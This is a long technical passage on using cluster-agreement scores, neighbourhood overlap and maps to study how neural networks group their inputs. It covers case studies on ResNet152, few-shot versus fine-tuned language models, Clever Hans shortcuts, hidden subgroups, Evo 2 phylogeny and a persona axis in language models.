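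A permutation test shows whether a score could be due to chance. The researcher shuffles the cluster assignments, for example 1,000 times, and counts how often the shuffled ARI is at least as high as the real one. For the six points, this happens in 60 per cent of shuffles. Romano and colleagues also derive an upper limit on this probability that requires no shuffling. If T is z standard deviations above its expected value, the probability of a result at least this high is at most 1/(1 + z²). For the six points, z is 0.82 and the limit is 60 per cent, equal to the actual probability. A limit of 5 per cent requires a z of about 4.4.

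The test only checks whether the partitions are unrelated, so with thousands of activations, an ARI of 0.007 can easily pass. It also assumes that the researcher chose the clustering in advance. If they tried 30 layers and reported the best score, they should apply the same shuffle of the labels to every layer, take the best of the 30 scores, and repeat this many times.

A margin of error indicates how much the score would vary with another sample of inputs. One way to estimate it is to recalculate the ARI on many random halves of the data and measure the spread. Halves are convenient because, for an average, this spread matches the uncertainty of the full sample. If single values have variance σ², the average of m values drawn from n varies around the full average with variance σ²(1/m − 1/n). For m = n/2, this equals σ²/n, the variance of the full sample's average. The same should hold roughly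 for the ARI if the clusters are large.

The more common bootstrap draws n points with replacement, which inflates the measured agreement when clusters are small. Two copies of the same activation are always together in both partitions, so they count as agreement. In clusters of five, each activation shares its cluster with four others, and the resample contains on average about one more copy of it. About a fifth of the pairs within clusters would therefore be two copies of the same activation.

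The resampled units should be independent. For example, a resample of the night-sky prompts should keep or drop all the phrasings for Sirius together. Treating every prompt as independent would make the margin of error far too small.

Keeping the original clusters on each half measures only the uncertainty in the score, while running the clustering algorithm again on each half also includes the algorithm's instability. Twenty runs with different random seeds give 190 pairwise scores, but those scores come from only 20 independent runs, and one unusual run affects 19 of them.

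## What have agreement scores shown about how networks group their inputs?

The usefulness of an adjusted Rand index (ARI) depends on the quality of the clusters used to compute it. K-means returns as many clusters as the user asks for and tends to produce compact, rounded ones, but a network's activations can form any number of groups of any shape. Several of the most detailed studies therefore use density-peak clustering, which finds places where activations are densely packed and builds a group around each one.

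### Finding peaks in the full feature space

Alex Rodriguez and Alessandro Laio published the original method in 2014, and its users had to pick out the peaks by eye. The automatic version comes from *Automatic topography of high-dimensional data sets by non-parametric Density Peak clustering*, by d'Errico, Facco and colleagues (2018). It starts by estimating the density around each activation from r, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour:

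density = k / (n · c · r^m)

Here n is the number of activations, m is their intrinsic dimension, and c is a constant that depends on m. The formula divides the share of activations inside a small ball by the ball's volume. Using the intrinsic dimension is essential. With m = 10, a distance 1 per cent longer lowers the density by about 10 per cent. With m = 4,096, the number of axes in a typical language model, the same change would lower the density by a factor of 5 × 10¹⁷.

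A peak is an activation that is denser than all of its k nearest neighbours and is not a near neighbour of any denser activation. Every other activation joins the cluster of its nearest denser activation. Following these links leads through increasingly dense activations to a peak, so a cluster can be long or bent.

Random crowding in a finite sample also creates peaks, and the last step removes them. Where two clusters touch, the densest point on the border is the saddle, like a pass between two mountains. The algorithm merges a cluster into its neighbour if

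log( peak density / saddle density ) < 2Z · √[ (4k + 2) / (k(k − 1)) ]

The square root is the standard error of a log density, and the user chooses Z, which sets how strict the test is. With k = 30 and Z = 1.6, a peak must be about 3.3 times as dense as the saddle to pass. A peak of density 9 therefore passes next to a saddle of density 2 but not next to one of density 4.

The method needs only distances and an intrinsic dimension, so it doesn't require a low-dimensional map. D'Errico and colleagues point out that if the intrinsic dimension is 10, any description in two or three coordinates loses information. The method also works on curved manifolds, because each density estimate uses only a small neighbourhood. But high-dimensional data are hard to sample well, which forces the user to lower Z and accept some false clusters.

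### Neighbourhood overlap

Neighbourhood overlap compares two layers without clustering either of them. It is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours in one layer that are also among its k nearest in the other, averaged over inputs. This is the same score as the share of neighbours kept, which is used to check maps, but with a second layer in place of the map.

We can also measure overlap with a set of labels, as the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that have the same label as the input.

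### From light and dark photographs to 300 classes

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) used both tools in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* to follow photographs through ResNet152, a widely used image classifier with about 150 layers. They took 90,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 from each of 300 classes. Nearly all ImageNet classes are kinds of animal or artefact (human-made object), so the researchers could score the clusters against both the 300 classes and these two large groups.

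The raw photographs formed two main peaks, one for light images and one for dark ones. By layer 34, only one peak remained. A few very simple images, such as dots on a plain background, had become near neighbours of almost everything, and one was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 photographs. The intrinsic dimension is also highest around this layer, which makes separate peaks harder to detect, so the single peak is weaker evidence than the peaks found later.

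Two large peaks appeared at layer 97 and still contained 97 per cent of the photographs at layer 142. Animals dominated one and artefacts the other, and the ARI with these two groups rose to 0.22. If two equal groups are split into two equal clusters, with a share p of the items placed correctly, the ARI is (2p − 1)², so 0.22 corresponds to about 73 per cent placed correctly. The ARI with the 300 classes was still zero.

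The two peaks then broke up within about ten layers. Layer 145 had peaks for certain spiders, insects, dogs and four-wheeled vehicles, and by layer 152 there was roughly one peak per class. The ARI with the 300 classes rose from 0 to 0.55, while the ARI with the split between animals and artefacts fell back to 0.

Neighbours became orderly before the clusters did. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a thesis completed in 2022, gives both scores for the 300 classes:

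| Layer | Share of neighbours in the same class | ARI with the 300 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 148 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 151 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The two measures rose in a similar order during training. At the network's output, the share of neighbours in the same class rose mostly in the first 13 of 90 passes through the data, while the ARI rose steadily to the end.

### Did the network lose the two large groups?

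The fall to zero could mean that the network no longer separates animals from artefacts, but it would also occur if the network kept the two groups perfectly apart while separating the classes within them. The ARI is close to zero whenever pure clusters are much finer than the labels.

In Doimo's training run, after one pass through the data, 90 per cent of an output activation's nearest neighbours already belonged to the same large group as the activation, compared with about half by chance. However, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) with the two large groups stayed low throughout training.

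Doimo and colleagues also examined how the peaks were arranged, building a tree by repeatedly joining the two peaks with the highest saddle between them. After each join, they linked the new cluster to every other peak using the average of the two joined peaks' log saddle densities. In the last layer, animals and artefacts still lay mostly on different sides of the tree. Mammals separated from other animals near the root. Dogs, birds, reptiles and insects had their own branches, and high saddles joined similar breeds of dog.

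The training labels did not indicate which classes are related, so the network must have learned this from the photographs. The researchers were struck by how closely the tree resembles a biological family tree. They attribute the resemblance to related animals looking alike, so it does not imply that the network learned any biology beyond appearance.

Scores for individual clusters can also show when one cluster lies inside another. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses two such scores to compare clusters from different layers of robot-control models. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared members by the number in either cluster, while the overlap coefficient divides it by the size of the smaller cluster. If a cluster of 20 owls in one layer lies entirely within a cluster of 100 birds in another, the Jaccard index is 0.2 but the overlap coefficient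 is 1.

### Sudden or gradual change?

From layer 10 to layer 142 of ResNet152, adjacent layers shared about 95 per cent of their nearest neighbours. The overlap then dropped to 55 per cent in a single step. Earlier studies had found much smoother change with measures based on correlation, such as linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Linear CKA lists the inner products between all pairs of centred activations in each of two layers, then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists.

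Doimo and colleagues explain the difference partly by scale. Linear CKA responds to large-scale structure, so a layer that separates animals from artefacts already resembles the output by this measure. Suppose the output gives each of 300 classes its own point, with 10 per cent of the variance along the direction that separates two equal groups of classes and the rest spread equally over the other 298 directions. A layer that distinguishes only the two groups then has a CKA of 0.89 with the output, although fewer than one in a hundred of an input's neighbours in that layer share its class.

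Their experiments support this explanation. With a very narrow Gaussian kernel, CKA showed the same jump as neighbourhood overlap. Widening the kernel made the change more gradual, so each description is right at its own scale.

Their other explanation is that earlier studies mostly used simpler data, such as handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. These datasets have only ten classes and no deep hierarchy, so a network needs fewer steps to separate the classes. For the digits, 78 per cent of neighbours shared a label even in the raw images. When the researchers trained ResNet152 on such data, the overlap with the labels rose earlier and less abruptly than for ImageNet.

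How the clusters form across the layers also depends on the network's design. In his thesis, Doimo examined a Vision Transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Its clusters began to match the classes around the middle of the network, and the match improved gradually. Its final ARI with the 300 classes was about 0.55, the same as for ResNet152, so clusters can match the classes this well without a sudden change near the output.

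### Worked examples and fine-tuning in language models

A language model can get better at a task through few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights, or through fine-tuning, which trains the weights further on the task. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) asked whether both methods lead to the same groupings. They clustered the activations at the last token of the prompt for 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from the MMLU benchmark.

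| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject ARI, no examples | about 0.25 | about 0.25 | below 0.18 |
| Subject ARI, five examples | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Answer ARI, five examples | below 0.05 | 0.35–0.40 | below 0.05 |
| Answer ARI, fine-tuned | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Few-shot prompting mainly affected the early layers. Agreement between clusters and subjects peaked around layer 4 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and layer 7 of 80 in Llama-3-70B. In 75 of the 77 clusters in Llama-3-8B, over 80 per cent of the members came from one subject, and related subjects such as chemistry and physics were close together on the tree. Fine-tuned models grouped questions by subject no more clearly than the original models did without examples.

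Fine-tuning instead changed the later half of the network, where four or five large clusters formed, most of them dominated by one answer letter. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the neighbourhood overlap between the original and fine-tuned models also fell from 0.5 to about 0.3 between layers 13 and 17. Yet fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and the original given five examples both answered about 65 per cent of questions correctly, so models can perform similarly with very different groupings. The difference was much smaller in Llama-3-70B.

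Some of the subject clusters may form partly because the prompts share most of their text. The researchers took their examples from a set with only five per subject. If the examples matched the question's subject, as is usual with this benchmark, all five-example prompts on one subject contained the same five examples. Giving every question examples from a random other subject would separate this effect from any improvement in how the model represents the topic.

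The answer scores, by contrast, are better than they look. If the labels are the correct answers, as the researchers' comparison of these scores with accuracy suggests, even clusters that matched the model's choices perfectly could not reach 1. With four equally common answers, an accuracy of p and evenly spread errors, such clusters would have an ARI of

( (4p − 1) / 3 )²

The three fine-tuned models had accuracies of about 65, 78.5 and 62 per cent. If the clusters followed the models' choices, these accuracies would give agreement scores of 0.28, 0.51 and 0.24. The actual scores were close, at 0.25, 0.45 and 0.20, so the clusters seem to follow those choices well.

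Fine-tuning can make a network's clusters match the labels less closely. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) applied the same clustering to ten base models and 100 fine-tuned versions. They labelled each of 9,974 prompts by which of ten training sets it came from. Fine-tuned models generally had fewer clusters and a lower ARI, though the scores varied widely between models and layers.

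Harada and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning merges small groups into broader, more meaningful ones. However, fine-tuning also raised the intrinsic dimension in nearly all the models, and models with a higher dimension had fewer clusters. Separate peaks are harder to establish in more dimensions, so the method may account for part of the decline in the number of clusters.

### Do different networks agree?

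Studies that compare separately trained networks often use neighbourhood overlap, which doesn't require clustering each network's features first. Much of this work tests the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve, even if one learns from text and another from images.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger networks can look more similar by chance. For measures such as CKA, the score of two unrelated networks grows with the length of their activation vectors relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Deeper networks have more pairs (1,024 for two networks with 32 layers each), so their best match tends to be higher by chance.

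To correct for both, they used a permutation test that repeatedly shuffles one network's inputs and compares the real best score with the best score from each shuffle. After the correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures, but neighbourhood overlap between image and text models remained well above chance. They concluded that networks come to agree on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

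Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that this agreement is coarser than it seems. The original evidence came from only 1,024 captioned pictures, and in a set that small, a car's nearest neighbours may just be the few other vehicles. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour in an image model can be a car in the same pose, while in a text model it is a caption about the same make of car.

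They therefore kept the original 1,024 pictures as queries and searched for neighbours in ever larger collections. When they compared each query's ten nearest neighbours, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew to 15 million. The overlap between models trained on the same kind of data stayed stable. The overlap between the image and language models also held up when the number of neighbours was set to 1 per cent of the collection. The two kinds of model thus seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

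The dispute is partly about what counts as local, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about the same share of the data as 150,000 out of 15 million. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds a score for large-scale structure. For each network, it links inputs in order of distance, closest first, and keeps only the links that join groups not yet connected. The score measures how many of these links two networks share.

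### What a low score leaves open

The labels may also be too fine for the clusters, the reverse of the problem in ResNet152. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) studied how seven language models group 36,308 Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. They divided the activations into 28 clusters with k-means and compared the clusters with the labels using adjusted mutual information (AMI). The best layer of each model scored only 0.17 to 0.21.

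The silhouette score was highest with two clusters, which largely separated positive comments from negative ones, with a balanced accuracy of 78 to 84 per cent. Even with 28 clusters, comments with different emotions from the same family, such as fear and nervousness, shared a cluster about twice as often as comments from different families.

One remedy is to score the clusters at several levels of detail. *Enhancing VICReg* (2025) does this for CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form a hierarchy, by setting the number of clusters to the number of classes at each level. However, it uses the unadjusted Rand index. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) would make the levels easier to compare because it corrects for chance.

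The labels may also be unreliable. Annotators often disagreed about nervousness, for example, so a model that grouped it with fear may not have been wrong. Iyer and colleagues therefore describe their result as a mismatch with one set of labels, not with human psychology.

The clustering algorithm can cause a drop in agreement. In VGG19, an older image classifier, the ARI with animals and objects dropped abruptly after one layer. Doimo found that this layer had moved two large peaks closer together without mixing their members, and that the algorithm had then merged them. The number of peaks also depends on how one estimates density. For ResNet152's input images, a fixed k of 30 gave four peaks, while choosing k separately for each point gave 49. The choice of activations also affects the score. In the smallest of the seven language models, replacing the last token's activation with an average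 over the comment's tokens cut the AMI from 0.17 to 0.05.

Repeating the clustering can expose unstable results. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) reports the adjusted Rand index (ARI) among five k-means runs on GPT-2's token vectors. Agreement was far above chance but fell as the number of clusters increased. If two runs on the same vectors disagree, a low ARI between two networks is weak evidence that the networks differ.

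Finally, a layer may contain information about the labels without forming clusters. A linear classifier can draw a boundary through an evenly filled region, where density-peak clustering finds nothing to separate. In ResNet152, the accuracy of such classifiers rose almost steadily from layer to layer, even across layers where the ARI was zero. For the emotions, linear classifiers reached an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.36 to 0.40 across the 28 labels, although the clusters barely matched those labels.

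Neighbourhood overlap can detect this kind of order without training a classifier. Doimo also examined Image GPT, which was trained to predict pixels without class labels. Its ARI with the 300 classes was close to zero in every layer, but at layer 20, 35 per cent of an image's nearest neighbours belonged to its own class, about a hundred times the chance level. AlexNet, which was trained on the labels, reached only 37 per cent at its output.

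## Have these methods revealed anything that was not already known?

A score that compares clusters with existing labels can only confirm groupings that are already known. Most published maps have the same limit, because researchers colour the points by class, and separate patches of colour show only that the network separates the classes it was trained to separate. To discover something new, researchers have to find a group that no label describes and then confirm it with a check that doesn't depend on the map.

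Even when such a map seems to confirm that a network has learned to separate classes, the evidence can be weak. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2016) mapped 2,000 handwritten digits with t-SNE and calculated what share of each point's six nearest neighbours on the map had the same label. The share was 98 per cent for the last hidden layer of a trained network, but it was 84 per cent for the same layer before any training and 89 per cent for the raw pixels. Clusters of points with the same label are therefore poor evidence of learning unless they are absent from a map of the untrained network.

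### Light and dark street numbers

Rauber and colleagues made their discovery with SVHN, a harder data set of small colour photographs of digits from house numbers. They trained a plain network and a convolutional one to recognize the digits, then mapped the last hidden layer of each. The points for each digit formed two clusters instead of one on both maps, most clearly on the convolutional network's. When the researchers looked at the pictures, they found that one cluster contained dark digits on light backgrounds and the other contained light digits on dark backgrounds. Hundreds of publications had used these photographs, and the researchers knew of none that described this split.

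The difference is irrelevant to which digit a picture shows, so the researchers tried removing it. They converted the pictures to greyscale, blurred them slightly and replaced each pixel with an estimate of how steeply the brightness changes there. A picture and its negative then look the same, because reversing the brightness changes the direction of each slope but not its steepness. When they trained the same network designs on the new pictures, accuracy rose from 77.4 to 81.3 per cent for the plain network and from 93.8 to 94.4 per cent for the convolutional one. The double clusters also disappeared from the maps.

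The filter almost guaranteed that they would vanish, so the gain in accuracy is the better evidence. But the filter also removes colour and gradual changes in lighting, which could also have improved accuracy, and earlier work had already found that evening out the contrast sometimes helps with this data set. Inverting only the pictures with light digits, so that every digit was dark, would have tested the explanation more directly.

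### A copyright tag and a strip of padding

The best-known case involves PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that served as a benchmark for years. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a copyright tag near the bottom edge, and apparently nobody had noticed that a classifier could use the tag to identify them as horse pictures.

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, found out by using layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's output f(x) among the pixels so that their relevances R add up to it:

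Σ Rₚ = f(x)

Plotting the relevances gives a heatmap for each picture. In the heatmap of a horse picture, nearly all the relevance lay on the tag. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that is not a deep network. It recognized horses about as well as the deep network used for comparison (an average precision of 80.5 against 81.6 per cent), so its test results did not reveal the problem.

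Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, confirmed that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the model no longer recognized the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the model detected a horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the deep network.

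People often credit this discovery to clustering, but it came from looking at individual heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced clustering because nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps one by one. They shrank each heatmap to 20 by 20 values and linked it to its nearest neighbours. If W is the table of links (1 for linked, 0 for not) and D is a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's number of links, the method uses the eigenvalues of

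L = D − W

If a group of heatmaps has no links to the rest, multiplying L by a list with 1 for each member of the group and 0 for everything else gives zero in every entry. Each member's entry is its total number of links minus its number of links to other members, and these two numbers are equal. Each separate group therefore adds one zero eigenvalue. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the researchers looked for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

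For the Fisher vector model's horse pictures, this gave four groups. In one, the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other show-jumping scenery. In the other two, it relied on the tag, with portrait pictures in one group and landscape pictures in the other. Clustering the photographs themselves revealed no such groups, probably because the tag covers so few pixels.

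The clustering also found something new, this time in the deep network. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges of non-square ones. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. When they changed the padding method, it had a strong effect on the network's output.

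### Hidden groups on which a classifier fails

A classifier can be accurate on average and still fail on a small group within a class. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) searched for such groups without labels for them. They trained an image classifier as usual, used UMAP to reduce the dimensionality of its last hidden layer's activations, and clustered each class separately. They then trained a second classifier to minimize the loss on whichever cluster had the highest average loss.

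Three of their four tests used groups that were known in advance but withheld from the method. In Waterbirds, for example, most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water, so classifiers tend to fail on the exceptions. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and only 6 per cent of the blond faces are men's. The fourth test used photographs of skin lesions, and its score is the probability that a malignant lesion ranks above a benign one.

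| Data | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, with clusters | Overall, standard training | Overall, with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Digits with few 8s | 93.9% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 94.6% |
| Skin lesions (biopsied group) | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.957 | 0.927 |

The study's abstract gives a larger gain of up to 22 percentage points. That figure comes from Waterbirds, where accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 60.7 to 83.3 per cent when the rare groups were more common in the data used to choose the final version of each network.

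The clusters were far from exact. In CelebA, one cluster held at least 88 per cent of the blond men, but blond men could make up as little as 14 per cent of that cluster. Training with the true group labels gave 89.3 per cent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 53.7 per cent for training with the clusters. Clustering features from a separate network trained on a much larger set of pictures raised the latter figure to 87.3 per cent. On the other data sets, the original features worked better.

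The real discovery came from the skin pictures. About half of the benign ones contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify, and the researchers already had labels for the patch. But in 70 per cent of their runs, the benign pictures without a patch split into further clusters. In one of these clusters, at least 77 per cent of the lesions had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with under 7 per cent in each of the others. The clustering did not use the biopsy records, so they are an independent check. The group also matters to doctors, because the standard classifier scored 0.957 overall but only 0.875 on the biopsied lesions. Finding the group did not fix this problem, as the last row of the table shows.

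### The tree of life in a genome model

Evo 2 is a language model for DNA, trained on genomes from all domains of life (Arc Institute, *Evo 2*, 2026). In 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire reported that distances between Evo 2's activations for different bacteria follow the bacteria's evolutionary distances, meaning the lengths of the branches connecting them on the evolutionary tree.

*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), an independent replication, followed the same procedure with 2,458 species. For each species, the researchers ran stretches of DNA covering about 5 per cent of the genome through the model and averaged the activations at layer 24. They measured the distance between species in three ways: the angle between their averages, the shortest path through a graph linking each species to its 27 nearest neighbours (as in Isomap), and the angle after a linear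 projection to ten dimensions, trained to match distances on the phylogenetic tree.

| Distance in Evo 2 | Correlation with the tree, Goodfire | Correlation with the tree, replication |
|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Shortest path | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Angle after projection | 0.98 | 0.50 |

A projection trained on the answers could memorize them, so Goodfire tested it on whole branches of the tree that it had left out, about 20 per cent of the species. This is a strong test, and a correlation of 0.98 is remarkable. The replicators got only 0.50, even though they tested their projection on the same species they had trained it on, which should have raised the score. They suspect that their species covered the tree less evenly than Goodfire's. Goodfire did not specify how it chose its species, so the two reports alone cannot establish whether this explains the gap.

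Biologists already had the tree, which served as the reference for comparison, so the discovery is about the network. How much it reveals depends on what else could produce the correlation. Related bacteria tend to have similar proportions of the four DNA letters and of short sequences of letters. Averaging over many stretches of a genome hides individual genes but preserves these proportions, so a model that recorded nothing else might still place relatives close together. Calculating the same correlations directly from the proportions would show how much Evo 2 adds.

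*Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome* (Wu, 2026) reports that a linear map closely matches the activations of GenomeOcean, a separately trained genome model, to those of Evo 2. The structure they share is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but both models' activations could reflect the same simple proportions.

### An axis of personas

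PCA produced a finding that researchers could test by intervening on the models. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers had language models play many characters and ran PCA on the average activations for each character. The first component ran from roles similar to the models' usual helpful assistant to fantastical and mystical ones, even though the analysis used no labels for which roles resembled the assistant.

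The researchers then defined an axis more simply, as the difference between the average activation for the default assistant and the average for the roles. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook later updated to cover this work, reports that keeping activations within a normal range along this axis substantially reduced the models' drift into harmful behaviour. The first principal component performed about as well in the experiments. *The Assistant Axis* still recommends the simple difference, because the first component could mean something else in another model and could change with the list of roles.

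### How much did the pictures contribute?

Only the street-number discovery began with someone looking at a two-dimensional map and ended with an experiment. Hoyt and Owen also found their two kinds of bag on a t-SNE map, but nobody tested what happened to the distinction in later layers. An algorithm found the aeroplane padding by clustering heatmaps, and Lapuschkin and colleagues describe their t-SNE plot as optional. In the persona study, a list of the roles at each end of the first component would have been enough to make the discovery. For the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers made the discovery with a learned dictionary and used PCA afterwards to draw the curve.

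The skin-lesion case falls in between. UMAP improved the clusters as a step in a calculation, and no one had to look at a map to find the biopsied group. However, looking at maps helped Sohoni and colleagues design the method, because they could see that k-means was missing small, well-separated clusters.

The tag, the padding, the coloured patches and the light and dark digits found with image classifiers were all visible to anyone who opened the right pictures. De Bodt and colleagues advise investigating odd shapes on a map because they can point to faults in the data or its preparation, and maps may be most useful for finding such faults. A fault in the pictures is also easy to confirm by editing them and running the network again. No such edit exists for a weekday ring, which is one reason its meaning took much longer to test.

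### The maps that nobody publishes

These cases show that discoveries are possible but not how often a map leads to one, because researchers rarely report the maps in which they found nothing. The number of unreported maps can be large. Someone who studies a network with 32 layers and tries three perplexities makes 96 maps. If a striking but meaningless pattern appeared in 1 per cent of maps, independently of the others, the chance of seeing at least one would be

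1 − 0.99⁹⁶ = 62 per cent

The true chance is lower because maps of neighbouring layers resemble each other, but a reader who sees only the best map cannot correct for the other 95.

Choosing settings automatically can make this worse. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) lists the silhouette score among the measures used to pick settings for t-SNE and UMAP. Picking the map with the highest silhouette score favours distinct clusters whether or not the activations have any.

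A plausible explanation of a pattern is weak evidence that the network learned it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead fish. It warns that several popular ways of explaining networks, including sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative. Comparing maps of digits with those from an untrained network is one such test.

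An unlabeled group may also be less novel than it seems. In *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself*, Lindsey describes using a protein language model to look for entirely new proteins in viruses that infect bacteria. Most of the candidates turned out to be proteins that traditional annotation methods had missed.

One simple improvement is to report how often a pattern appears. Sohoni and colleagues stated that the biopsied group emerged in 70 per cent of their runs, so readers know that it is neither a fluke nor guaranteed. The Evo 2 replicators disclosed that an earlier run with fewer species produced a cleaner plot than their final one. They did the work in October 2025 but took about five months to publish it because they had not got around to writing it up. Other weak replications have probably never been published.
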